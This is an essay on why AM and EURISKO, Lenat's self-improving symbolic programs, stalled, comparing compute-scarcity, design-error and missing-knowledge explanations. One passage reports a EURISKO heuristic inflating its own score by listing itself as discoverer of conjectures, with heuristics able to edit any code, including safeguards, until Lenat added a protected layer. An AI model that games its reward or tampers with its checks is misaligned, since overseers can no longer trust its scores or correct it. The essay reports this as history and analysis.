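# Too little computation or the wrong design: why symbolic self-improving programs stalled

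## The case that the machines were too small

Douglas Lenat wrote two programs, AM in the mid-1970s and EURISKO a few years later, to make discoveries and to get better at making them. AM started from elementary set theory and looked for new mathematical concepts. EURISKO also looked for new heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing what to try. Both programs were symbolic, so a person could read every rule and definition in them, and both stalled after some early discoveries. According to the design-error explanation, hand-designed programs that rewrite their own rules would have stalled on any machine. Lenat himself later concluded that the two programs had started with too little knowledge of the world. The compute-scarcity explanation is that they stalled because Lenat had too little computation and data, and that they would have kept making discoveries with enough of both.

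### A factor of a million

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford's AI laboratory, made the general argument in May 1976, when EURISKO was barely an idea. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, he compared the computers of the day with animal nervous systems and found, by two methods, that the computers had about a million times too little computing power.

One route went through vision. The human eye handles about ten images a second, and Moravec took the visual cortex to be about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation, such as filtering. So a person applies some 10,000 simple operations a second to a million-pixel image. A PDP-10, the typical large computer of an AI laboratory, needed about 160 seconds for one such operation, even in tightly hand-written code. Multiply, and the machine is 1.6 million times too slow. (He then knocked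 off roughly a factor of ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.)

The other route used information theory. Moravec defined the "compute power" of a machine as

$$CP = \sum_i \frac{-p_i \log_2 p_i}{t_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the machine goes next into state $i$ and $t_i$ is the expected time of that transition. A PDP-10 executed about one instruction per microsecond, choosing among $2^5$ instructions, $2^4$ registers and $2^{18}$ memory locations. That makes 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits a second as an upper bound. For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each firing or not firing once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. Both sums are rough, and Moravec admitted that the assumptions about neurons were open to attack.

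Lenat wrote AM in the programming language Lisp, and a Lisp program had less computing power available than the headline figure suggests. Moravec estimated that time-sharing cut each user's portion of a PDP-10 to about a million bits a second, that a high-level language reduced this by another factor of ten, and that an interpreter could bring it down to 10,000. That is four billion times less than 40 trillion. AM kept some of its code compiled, so it was not slowed by the full amount.

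Moravec thought that researchers short of computing power spend their years looking for tricks to save computation, "even where there is no evidence that they exist", while researchers with power to spare can test rival schemes against each other and improve whichever does best. He compared this to flight, where a shingle will fly if the engine is strong enough, and people refine wings fastest once they have something in the air. He also expected the gains to compound, since better compilers and programs would improve the systems people were using to write them. He did not promise, however, that a stalled program would start up again on a faster machine.

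Moravec's dates were badly off. He expected a million dollars to buy human-equivalent hardware by about 1986. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) still ranked the best robots with the simpler invertebrates, and hoped that a thousandfold gain over the next decade would bring them up to reptiles. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) moved his date for sufficiently powerful cheap machines to the 2020s. By then he put the brain at about $10^{14}$ operations a second, or around a thousand for each neuron. Throughout, he maintained that AI improves at the rate its researchers get faster computers.

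John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp and founder of the Stanford laboratory, responded to the 1976 essay in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would reach human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, though he granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. He also argued that anyone with a brute-force solution to vision could already have demonstrated it slowly, because by Moravec's own numbers a PDP-10 could process one large picture completely in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and the newer KL-10 model could do it in about nine hours.

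This is a good objection, and it also applies to EURISKO, because a slow machine delays answers but does not obviously explain why they stop. A defender of the compute view could reply that when the number of candidates grows exponentially, a long enough delay looks the same as a stop. The defender could also return to Moravec's point that slow machines hold back researchers, since nobody debugs a method that takes nine hours per picture.

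Another difficulty is that estimates based on the retina and the visual cortex are weak evidence about AM and EURISKO, which did no sensing. Moravec partly conceded this in a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, where he called the view that existing hardware suffices "preposterous for sensing" but allowed that it can seem plausible for reasoning. It is more useful to look at how much computing Lenat's computers could do in a day.

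### What Lenat's machines could get through

A programmer who goes by white-flame has put AM's surviving files online and, in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, quotes the hardware specification from Lenat's thesis. AM ran on a PDP-10 with a KI-10 processor and 256K words of memory, of which the Lisp system took 140K. At 36 bits a word, that left about half a megabyte for all of AM's knowledge and working data, plus a separate area for compiled code. The memory limit also affected the program's design.

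EURISKO ran on the Xerox 1100, a personal Lisp machine. Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that the program spent 1,300 hours of processor time on a single task, designing fleets for a science-fiction war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. The program altered a fleet, fought simulated battles with it, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Each simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, so even if EURISKO had spent all 1,300 hours on battles, it would have completed only 2,600 to 39,000 of them.

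EURISKO was slower still in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered roughly a thousand new concepts, or one every half hour, and some 200 of them were interesting. The new concepts included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot (a slot is a labelled field that holds one kind of fact about a concept). EURISKO therefore made one useful addition to its own machinery about every 28 hours.

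Moravec observed that the price of an electronic function, adjusted for gains in speed and reliability, had fallen tenfold every five years. Twenty years at that rate gives a factor of 10,000. This gives a rough sense of how much faster a later machine would be, though it is projected from a price trend and not measured on a Xerox 1100.

| EURISKO's work | On the Xerox 1100 | On a machine 10,000 times faster |
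|---|---|---|
| The whole fleet-design effort | 1,300 hours | about 8 minutes |
| One simulated battle | 2 to 30 minutes | 0.01 to 0.18 seconds |
| One new mathematical concept considered | half an hour | 0.18 seconds |
| One useful new heuristic or slot | 28 hours | 10 seconds |
| Interval between Lenat's inspections | about 12 hours | about 4 seconds |

Most of this table presents the compute case at its strongest. A program that considers only a thousand mathematical ideas in total has hardly been tested, and if it really could produce a useful heuristic every ten seconds, it would produce over a thousand in an afternoon.

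The bottom row is the problem. Each morning, after about twelve hours of machine time overnight, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he judged invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the tournament win and the program 40%. On the faster machine, he would have had to do this review every four seconds. Unless something else takes over that job, most of the extra speed is wasted.

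The size of the search space also limits how much faster machines would have helped. Lenat counted about 50 parameters per ship with around ten values each, which gives about $10^{50}$ possible designs for a single ship, before counting the ways to combine ships into a fleet. For a program that tries every design, running ten thousand times faster covers only four more parameters in the same time. The extra speed would help much more if the program's own rules guided the search well, but whether they would have kept doing so is in dispute between this explanation and its rivals.

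The symbolic programs were also short of data. For the fleet game, Lenat typed in 146 concepts by hand, at about half a page each, or about 73 pages in total. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel mentioned the "trillions of tokens" of Internet text behind present language models (a token is a word or a piece of one). At roughly 500 tokens a page, one trillion tokens would fill two billion pages.

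The comparison slightly overstates the present's advantage. EURISKO did not need much text for the fleet game because the game's rules could settle any question about which fleet was better, and each battle produced new data. In mathematics, it could check whether a conjecture held on examples, but it had to rely on its own rules and on Lenat to judge whether a concept deserved attention. It beat human players at the game two years running, but Lenat wrote that it devised no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. He suspected that mathematicians had already found what there was to find, which may be right. Still, the program and the kind of machine were the same in both cases, so the difference in results fits a shortage of feedback better than a shortage of processor time.

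### Sutton's premises

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), gave the best-known statement of the compute view in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). The essay is barely more than a page long and never mentions AM or EURISKO. It starts with a fact about prices and ends with a recommendation about design.

The price of computation has been falling exponentially for decades. But a research project lasts only a few years, too short for the fall to matter much, so researchers plan as if the amount of computation they can use were fixed. If it were, almost the only way to improve a program would be to add knowledge of the problem. So they add what they know about chess openings or the human vocal tract, and the program gets better.

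Sutton fully accepts that this early improvement is real and satisfying to the researcher. But he holds that in the longer run a program given knowledge by hand reaches a plateau, and that the knowledge can even hold back further progress. One reason he gives is that researchers who spend time encoding knowledge have less time for general methods and grow attached to the approach they have invested in. The other is that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it worse at using extra computation.

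Meanwhile, two kinds of method keep improving as computation grows: search, in which a program tries many possibilities, and learning, in which it adjusts itself to data or to the results of its own play. These methods eventually overtake programs that rely on knowledge entered by hand. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models beat programs built with knowledge of words and phonemes. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

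Sutton's evidence is a historical pattern in four fields that he picked himself. In each field, a program can easily check whether it did well, though Sutton does not remark on this. It wins or loses the game, or gets the word right or wrong, so more computation can be used to improve a measurable result. AM judged which of its concepts were *interesting* by rules that Lenat had written, and it had no outside check to show when those rules had stopped being useful. The pattern may extend to programs like AM, but the chess results do not show that it does.

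### Three claims about computation

People who say that the old programs lacked computation may mean quite different things by it.

People who say the machines were too small may mean that AM and EURISKO, as Lenat wrote them, would have gone on making discoveries on a bigger machine. This same-program claim is the simplest version of the argument and the hardest to defend, because Lenat inspected EURISKO's output every day and weeded it. Anyone who holds the claim has to suppose that EURISKO could have done without his inspections, or that many more new rules would have included enough good ones to make up for the bad.

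The looser, same-family claim is that hand-written symbolic systems of this general kind would have kept improving as the machines grew, with people free to keep rewriting the programs. Moravec came closest to this view in 1976, when he wrote that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. McCarthy called that "simply false". Moravec also expected more computing power to expand what existing systems could do, among other things, and gave the example of MACSYMA, a hand-built program for symbolic algebra. Faster hardware did later greatly improve some symbolic methods, including chess search, which gives the claim some support, but chess search does not rewrite its own rules.

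The absorbing-method claim is that only methods built to turn computation into improvement would have kept going. This is clearly the claim Sutton argues for. He says the builders of the knowledge-based programs of the 1970s put the wrong things in, and he does not recommend running those programs on modern hardware. In his view, the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and people should "build in only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". Good approximations have to be found by search, which "should be by our methods, not by us".

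*The Bitter Lesson* implies that Lenat needed a different design, not merely a bigger computer. On the absorbing-method claim, hand-built knowledge is itself a cause of the plateau. The claim therefore agrees with the design-error explanation that AM and EURISKO would have stalled on any machine, but it adds that scarce computing power explains why researchers chose that design. In 1976 the general methods were hopeless on half a megabyte of memory, so a sensible researcher wrote heuristics by hand.

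EURISKO is hard to classify this way because it met Sutton's standard only in part. Lenat wanted a meta-method, a program that would find its own heuristics, and he let it examine and change them. Its fleet design work was mostly search, with simulated battles as the test and learned rules to narrow the next round. But the vocabulary in which EURISKO could express a heuristic came largely from Lenat, who engineered it so that small changes to a rule would usually produce another meaningful rule.

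### Brooks's reply

Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that Sutton had counted only one kind of human effort. The image-labelling networks that Sutton praised are convolutional, which means their designers built them to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. A network that had to learn this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation to train. People also choose the architecture for each problem, devise the training regime and label the examples. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that such a system succeeds without human knowledge, when people have only moved that knowledge into the system's design and training.

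He also disputed the premise that computation would keep getting cheaper. He wrote that Moore's law was slowing and that since about 2006 faster chips had also drawn more power. A self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for its computing, compared with 20 for a human brain, and only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. He concluded from the same seventy years that one should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

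Sutton's essay partly answers the objection about convolution, since it names convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" as the few built-in notions that modern vision networks keep. He claims that less built-in content wins, and a network with one general assumption about space has far less built in than a catalogue of edge detectors. A commenter on Brooks's post put the matter better than either man, writing that both are right because the trick is to encode knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, and that it is not at all obvious how to do that. Another commenter questioned the power comparison, arguing that the total energy might be about equal because a person takes some 10,000 hours to master a skill while a network may train in days. Brooks replied that children pick up many concepts in seconds.

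Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, summed up Brooks's position as a denial that anyone has ever seen pure search and learning succeed. That seems historically correct, and it weakens a crude reading of Sutton, on which hand-design itself is the mistake. It does less to weaken the explanation of why EURISKO stalled, which depends on what was designed by hand. A designer who fixes the shape of a network still lets data revise its content, whereas Lenat wrote the content itself, the definitions and rules the program used to judge its own work, and had to keep renewing it by hand.

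The argument from cost has held up less well so far. The expense Brooks described did shut out most universities, but large companies still trained models on trillions of tokens.

### Whether language models fit the lesson

Language models are a strange test for Sutton's essay because they use enormous amounts of computation to imitate text that people wrote. When Patel asked in 2025 whether they are a case of the bitter lesson, Sutton said they are clearly a way of using massive computation, up to the limits of the Internet, but also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If that happened, language models would be one more example of an approach that relies on human knowledge and loses.

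Patel asked why one could not start with a language model and then train it on experience. Sutton said that nothing in principle forbids this, and that in every earlier case people could have started from human knowledge and scaled up afterwards. In practice, he said, it had always turned out badly, and he speculated that this was because people get locked into the approach they started with. Patel replied in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He reads the bitter lesson as advice to find the technique that makes the most effective and scalable use of computation, and he thinks imitation qualifies. He compared human data to fossil fuels, which are also non-renewable but did not put civilisation on a dead-end track.

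Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, objects to the analogy with games. A program can always get more information about a game by playing another round. But much of what a language model has to capture is human knowledge, so it needs people as a source. Synthetic text helps with the form of an answer but doesn't supply new facts. EURISKO's record divides the same way, between the war game, where it could always fight another battle, and everything else.

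In the 2025 interview, Patel pointed out that language models given further training by reinforcement learning had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different from the empirical world and more like standard planning, and that a mathematical system can have the goal of finding a proof. If Sutton is right, a program in AM's field, mathematics, can get far by computation alone, provided that it has a definite goal. But AM worked from a list of tasks and some rules about what looked promising, with no theorem to prove.

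Sutton's tone hardened somewhat during 2026. At MIT in May, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he treated language models as both an example of his lesson and a counterexample, and said "We just have to see" whether an opposing approach would supersede them. Jin (2026), in *强化学习之父*, reported from Shanghai in July that Sutton now thought the transfer of human knowledge to machines had reached its limit, because developers had used up many of the good sources. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. By then he had founded a company, and Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, gives its aim as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the figure Brooks had cited against him seven years earlier.

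Sutton's proposed design, OaK (for "options and knowledge"), broadly resembles EURISKO. The agent forms features of its situation and sets itself a sub-problem for each one. Solving a sub-problem gives it a skill, the skill adds to its model of the world, and new features develop from old ones. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* describes his goal as a system that manages variation, evaluation and selective retention by itself over long periods, a goal Lenat could have endorsed in 1983. Unlike in EURISKO, nobody writes the features or sub-problems in advance.

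OaK does not yet run at any scale. According to The Tech, Sutton told the MIT audience that it needs neural networks that can keep learning reliably, whereas conventional ones forget what they knew or lose the ability to learn anything new. He said the main reason he had no large examples to show was the lack of a method for this, not a shortage of computation.

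## The case that the design was wrong at any scale

Most of the evidence that the design was at fault comes from people who worked on it. Lenat reexamined AM for years after it stalled, and Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO to see how they worked. Both found faults in the programs' design that a faster machine would not have removed, though it might have made up for some of them.

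### Why edits to code stopped working

AM kept a record for each mathematical concept. The working part of the record was Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of the concept. For "set of sets", the code checked that something was a set whose members were all sets. To make a more general concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" throughout the code, create a record for whatever the new code defined, and look for examples later. As Lenat points out, AM was searching among small Lisp programs rather than mathematical ideas.

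AM had a stock of edits like this. It could chain two functions together, drop an argument, take out a recursion or swap one function for another. A high share of the results were useful mathematics, and Lenat called that share the hit rate. In 1976 he assumed that the same edits would work on heuristics, which were also Lisp code. But the edits almost always produced useless rules, and some did harm.

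Seven years after AM, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* traced the difference between mathematics and rules of thumb to representation, the language used to express a program's knowledge. Lisp has mathematical roots, so common mathematical functions are short in it, and a small change to one often produces another that mathematicians recognise. Lisp has no similar connection to rules of thumb. Lenat admitted that this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke".

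AM's hit rate also dropped as its definitions got longer. It built new definitions out of older ones, so they grew from a couple of lines to half a page. The problem was worse for the heuristics from the start, since many had a condition or an action more than a page of code long.

Two problems probably arise as code gets longer. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, and there is no reason to expect the number of useful ones to grow as fast. The lines also come to depend on one another. EURISKO had the second problem when it tried to generalise Lisp functions by deleting one of several conditions joined by AND. This works if the conditions are separate tests, but Lisp programmers also use AND to run steps in order, such as checking that a list is not empty before taking its first item. Deleting a step then causes an error. After several such errors, EURISKO recorded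 the distinction as a new heuristic.

### From sixty lines to three

Lenat first considered changing the representation in 1979. Many heuristics printed something near the end of their run, so he gave heuristics a slot for final printing and moved the print commands into it. He and his colleagues did the same for one kind of test or action after another, until no heuristic had a general IF or THEN part. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and Lenat reports that the old edits again produced a high percentage of good heuristics. In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982), Lenat counted over a hundred attributes of a heuristic that had proved useful to EURISKO.

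Lenat spread the same information over dozens of slots, so the heuristics did not get twenty times shorter in total, but an edit could change one piece and leave the rest alone. EURISKO also had information about what belonged in each slot. For the slot that defines new concepts, this included the code's format, its purpose and roughly how long it should take to run (about ten seconds per new concept). According to Lenat, edits then made sense almost all the time, whereas edits to a large block of unknown code almost never did.

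This recovery is good evidence for the design-error explanation. A faster computer cannot raise the hit rate, because it is a share of the edits tried. Lenat gives the lengths of the code before and after the redesign but not the hit rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. He also saw a large effect from better guidance when EURISKO simulated biological evolution. Random mutation made almost no progress. With rules about which traits to change together, progress was quick, and a single generation could produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears.

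### What a bigger machine would have bought

How much extra computation would have made up for the long definitions? That depends on how quickly the hit rate falls with length. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each added line halves it. If $h_3$ is the hit rate for 3 lines of code, the hit rate for $L$ lines is

$$h(L) = h_3 \cdot 2^{-(L-3)}$$

The number of edits needed for one useful result is $1/h(L)$, which doubles with each added line. A machine a million times faster can try a million times as many edits, so it can handle about 20 more lines, since a million is about $2^{20}$. Going from 3 lines to 60 takes 57 doublings, or a factor of about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$. On Moravec's trend of a tenfold gain every five years, that would take 86 years.

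Other assumptions give very different answers.

| How the hit rate falls | Extra computation to go from 3 lines to 60 | Length a millionfold gain pays for, starting from 3 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Halves with each added line | about $10^{17}$ times | 23 lines |
| Drops by 10% with each added line | about 400 times | about 134 lines |
| In inverse proportion to the square of the length | 400 times | 3,000 lines |
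| In inverse proportion to the length | 20 times | 3 million lines |

We cannot tell from Lenat's experience which row is right. Suppose one edit in five is useful in three-line code, about the share of EURISKO's new mathematical concepts that turned out to be interesting. At 60 lines, a 10% drop in that rate per added line leaves one useful edit in about 2,000, and halving it with each added line leaves one in $7 \times 10^{17}$. A researcher checking a few hundred edited heuristics would probably have found nothing good in either case.

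The two cases differ greatly on a faster machine, though. EURISKO took half an hour per mathematical concept, so 2,000 candidates would have taken 1,000 hours, less than it spent on the fleet game. On a machine 10,000 times faster, the wait for a useful edit would be six minutes under the 10% assumption and about four billion years under the halving assumption.

A low hit rate by itself therefore indicates how much computation the programs needed, but doesn't refute the explanation that they had too little. Lenat seems to have seen it this way too. When EURISKO worked on three-dimensional chips, about one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device. He wrote that if the rate had been one in a billion, the task would not have suited automation "in the 1980s". That rate is two million times lower, a difference that Moravec's trend would have made up by about 2014.

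But the computation needed for each new discovery may keep growing. AM's definitions got longer as it succeeded, because it built each round of discoveries from the previous one. If every added line halves the share of changes that are useful, hardware that doubles in speed every 18 months lets such a program handle only about one more line in that time. The program would still make progress, but so slowly that it would seem to have stopped. If the share fell more gently, the program could have kept going for a long time. The design-error explanation requires the steep fall, and the only evidence for it is Lenat's impression that long programs break easily and that his early edits to heuristics went badly.

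### Opening the control code

EURISKO could also edit the code that determined what it did next. It ran a loop in which it chose a topic, then a task, then a heuristic, and then reviewed the results. Lenat stored this loop as a concept like any other so that the program could improve it. He reports that its attempts "always resulted in bugs", and he blames its inadequate knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

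Being able to inspect its own control code did help EURISKO in other ways. It could explain what it was doing, use timing records to detect possible loops, and catch a heuristic whose quick first check ran slower than the full check. But it never managed to rewrite its control code to learn better, which is the main attraction of a reflective architecture, a design in which a program can inspect and change its own rules and control code.

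EURISKO did a little better with ordinary code. It had descriptions of 200 common Lisp functions and about half of its own functions. It found that one equality test, EQ, was a stricter version of another, EQUAL, and went through its own code swapping one for the other. Most of the swaps were useless or introduced bugs, but a few were improvements. It also tried putting an EQ test in front of EQUAL, which made EQUAL faster and so exposed a flaw in the Lisp system. Lenat found that EURISKO succeeded at programming only when it changed functions that someone had already broken up into slots. The control loop was also stored as a concept, so the repair that worked for the heuristics was apparently not enough for the loop.

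More computation could have dealt with some of the bugs. On a big enough machine, a program can make a thousand copies of itself, try a different change in each, and discard the copies that crash. But a copy that doesn't crash may still learn no better than the original, and someone has to run it for a long time and score what it produces to find out. Lenat judged that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the heuristic may have to produce a dozen concepts first. Testing a change to the control loop presumably takes even more effort, because the change affects every heuristic at once.

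EURISKO's heuristics could also inflate their own scores. One of the first heuristics it wrote soon reached a score of 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat found that whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Such tricks were hard to block because the heuristics could edit all the code, including any safeguard, so he finally added a small layer of code that they could not change. On a faster machine, EURISKO would have produced more of these tricks, and sooner.

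EURISKO's protected layer was written by hand and stayed fixed. That alone does not make the design wrong, since people also wrote the fixed search and learning methods that Sutton recommends. But those methods are usually tested against a result that the program cannot rewrite, such as a lost game.

### A rule that could run only once

Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, called Lenat and Brown's diagnosis correct but incomplete. A language that suits its subject gets a discovery program started, but the program keeps adding terms, and the language must still suit the subject after each addition. This is possible only if the program can use the concepts it produces as inputs. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, named this property closure.

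A program with 100 concepts and one way of combining them two at a time can make at most 10,000 new concepts from them. Without closure, it can make no more. At half an hour each, EURISKO would have needed 5,000 hours to go through them all, and a machine 10,000 times faster would finish in half an hour and then have nothing left to do. With closure, the program can combine the new concepts too, and according to Haase, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of rounds. More computation can make up for a low hit rate, but not for a lack of closure, which limits the number of possible discoveries.

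Many of AM's heuristics did have closure. When two classes overlapped, one heuristic defined the overlap as a new class, which could then overlap with something else. AM used it to reach prime numbers, after finding that some factorisations consist of just two numbers. Another heuristic restricted an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs. AM used it to go from adding numbers to adding primes, and so to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

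Haase's example of a heuristic without closure is CANONIZE, which took AM from lists to numbers. CANONIZE started with two tests of whether things are alike, a loose one $p_1$ and a strict one $p_2$. It looked for a function $f$ that puts things into a standard form, so that

$$p_1(x,y) \iff p_2(f(x), f(y))$$

In AM's case the loose test was "same size" and the strict test was "equal". The lists (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) have the same size but are not equal. If you replace every element with the letter T, both become (T, T, T) and are equal. Only a list's length is left after this change, so Lenat named the lists of Ts "Numbers". AM went on to define addition and multiplication on them, and it made all its more significant discoveries in number theory.

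AM never used CANONIZE again, and Haase argues that it could not have. The heuristic recognised only a few ways in which lists can differ, such as the order of their elements or an extra element, and a list of Ts has no such structure left to work on. AM also did not record the idea behind the step, that "same size" sorts all lists into classes, one for each number. It had a token for each class, and Lenat supplied the idea when he chose the name. Unlike AM, a mathematician can repeat the step to get from pairs of numbers to fractions or from whole numbers to remainders.

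Haase's argument about CANONIZE is convincing because it rests on what the code could recognise. It explains less of the stall as a whole, because CANONIZE was one of 243 heuristics and AM could have kept defining overlaps and restrictions for as long as it ran. However, these would all have involved the same kinds of object, and their definitions would have grown longer and longer.

Haase's own program, Cyrano, began as a close copy of AM's design, and Haase reports that it reproduced about half of AM's published performance. He then started again with a design in which every concept was either a type (a class of things) or a mapping between types, and a single network recorded which types contained which others. New concepts had the same form as old ones, so the program could always use them as input. In place of CANONIZE, Cyrano made real classes. Given a relation such as "same size",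 it mapped each list to the class of all lists related to it, for example all lists with five elements. It also turned operations on lists into operations on these classes, so joining two lists became adding two numbers.

Cyrano had not got far by March 1987. Haase hoped that it would find remainders, fractions and vectors once it had made "sufficient progress". Restoring closure had also brought back the exponential growth in possibilities, and he did not yet know how to prune them. He had programmed one method, which tried a new relation on a random sample and dropped it if the resulting classes were too large to distinguish much. He described his other ideas as speculation. A program with too many possibilities to prune is short of computation again. Cyrano is evidence that a designer can fix a rule like CANONIZE, but not that a program with closure keeps making discoveries.

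### Whether EURISKO could repair itself

When its representation became inadequate, EURISKO sometimes repaired it without human help, which weakens the design-error explanation. Lenat reports that it defined, on average, one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. In chip design, for instance, the slot that listed a device's parts filled up with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. One heuristic identified slots that were three times as full as the average and marked this one for splitting. Other heuristics divided it into gates, wires and several kinds of region.

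In mathematics, EURISKO detected that many of its new functions always gave the same answer, returned their input unchanged, or were the same as the function it had started from. It made a slot for each case.

EURISKO also raised its own hit rate by learning which edits to avoid. It once replaced AND with OR in a heuristic's quick check for relevance. The edited heuristic passed the check much more often but was never actually relevant. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake. Since most of these would be too sweeping, it gave each one only some chance of being followed and kept records. Two survived, one of which was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

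These repairs rule out the simplest design-error explanation, that a hand-designed program cannot change its own representation at all. It is less clear whether EURISKO could have kept making them. Lenat wrote that it seldom made new slots and would eventually thrash if the set of slots could not keep expanding, a problem he was still working on in 1983. He also suspected that the "rigid, traditional" organisation of its mathematical knowledge might be one reason it found no powerful new heuristics for mathematics. If he was right, EURISKO had failed to repair that fault in 500 hours of running.

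A defender of the compute-scarcity explanation could fairly ask what EURISKO would have done with five million hours. The best evidence would be its hit rate in each successive round as it added slots without human help, but Lenat does not report this. If the rate held steady, each discovery would take about as much computation as the last, and more computation would produce more discoveries. If it fell, the repairs were not keeping pace.

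Haase designed Cyrano from the start to keep its growing vocabulary usable, whereas Lenat had hoped that heuristics about heuristics would do this for EURISKO as it ran. Haase wrote that Lenat's approach could look like a failure, because those heuristics had ended up expressing much the same general principles that he had built into Cyrano. But he thought this judgment was unfair, arguing that a program's search methods become less effective as its vocabulary grows, so it must eventually be able to revise them too. EURISKO sometimes improved its heuristics, but all its attempts to change its control code ended in bugs.

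### Doubts about the diagnosis

It is hard to say how reliable these post-mortems are. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, found the program's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. Lenat conceded that his own account was circular, because he had drawn his criteria for success from the cases he used them to explain. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, complained that more than ten years after AM, nobody had rigorously tested any of the explanations.

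Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, suspected instead that AM did well because interesting concepts were densely packed around its starting point. In that case the heuristics hardly mattered, and a brute-force search would have needed only polynomially more computation. Lisp hardly mattered either, because AM very rarely used edits that changed code. This contradicts Lenat's description of such edits as AM's typical way of working.

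Dietterich had some evidence from Carnegie Mellon, where a student, Weimin Shen, had written a set of operators and applied them by brute force. They rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and several other operations without touching the internal code of the starting concepts. Haase also thought that an exhaustive search would eventually have found AM's results. By his count, multiplication was one edit away from AM's starting point, and the operation that finds a number's divisors was five edits away. But he took this as a reason to value the concepts AM formed along the way, because AM used them to identify which results were interesting.

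If Dietterich was right, Lenat and Brown were wrong about why AM succeeded, and a falling hit rate for edits to code cannot be the main reason it stopped. This only slightly strengthens the compute-scarcity explanation. Shen's operators reached roughly the same part of mathematics as AM by brute force, and nothing in Dietterich's account suggests that they went further. The dense region may have ended there. Dietterich's hypothesis also doesn't address EURISKO's record with heuristics, where Lenat's change of representation seems to have made the difference.

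By then Lenat had changed his mind again. In 1982 he had written that research on heuristics had lacked both the know-how to represent them and "the necessary number of machine cycles". Five years later, in a paper that Dietterich quotes, he and Edward Feigenbaum thought the ultimate limitation was that the program needed "a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine". They had expected the limitation to be processor time and had hoped it would be the need to learn new representations.

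## The case that the programs knew too little, and the Cyc project as its test

Lenat used the term "consensus reality" for what everybody knows but hardly anybody writes down, such as that water flows downhill or that a person lives for one continuous stretch of time. According to the missing-knowledge explanation, AM and EURISKO stalled because they contained almost none of this knowledge. Lenat acted on this diagnosis in 1984 by starting Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand, and he worked on it until his death in 2023.

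### MYCIN and the cholera patient

Lenat's diagnosis also drew on trouble with expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow field. MYCIN, one of the best known, advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, and it did as well as specialists when people used it as intended. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, described how MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else when a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before that. The case was a demonstration, and McCarthy assumed that a real doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea too.

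McCarthy called such programs brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their authors had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limits. MYCIN's variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for patients, doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Without variables for patients, MYCIN never compared one patient's infection with another's, and McCarthy thought it would be difficult to make the program learn from experience. If a user named a bacterium that scientists had identified after MYCIN was finished, it returned "unrecognized response".

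The Cyc project's paper *Common Sense Reasoning* attributes brittleness mainly to missing everyday knowledge, such as that wet metal may rust or that inanimate objects don't get diseases. McCarthy (1987) was less sure that more facts would be enough. In a letter to Lenat and Feigenbaum, he asked whether people could teach MYCIN about events in time by adding rules, or would have to rewrite it around a new ontology (the set of things a program can have information about). He guessed that MYCIN needed a new foundation, but that its rules could be transferred to it more or less intact. He also asked whether people would have to rewrite everything every five years.

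### Feigenbaum's bottleneck

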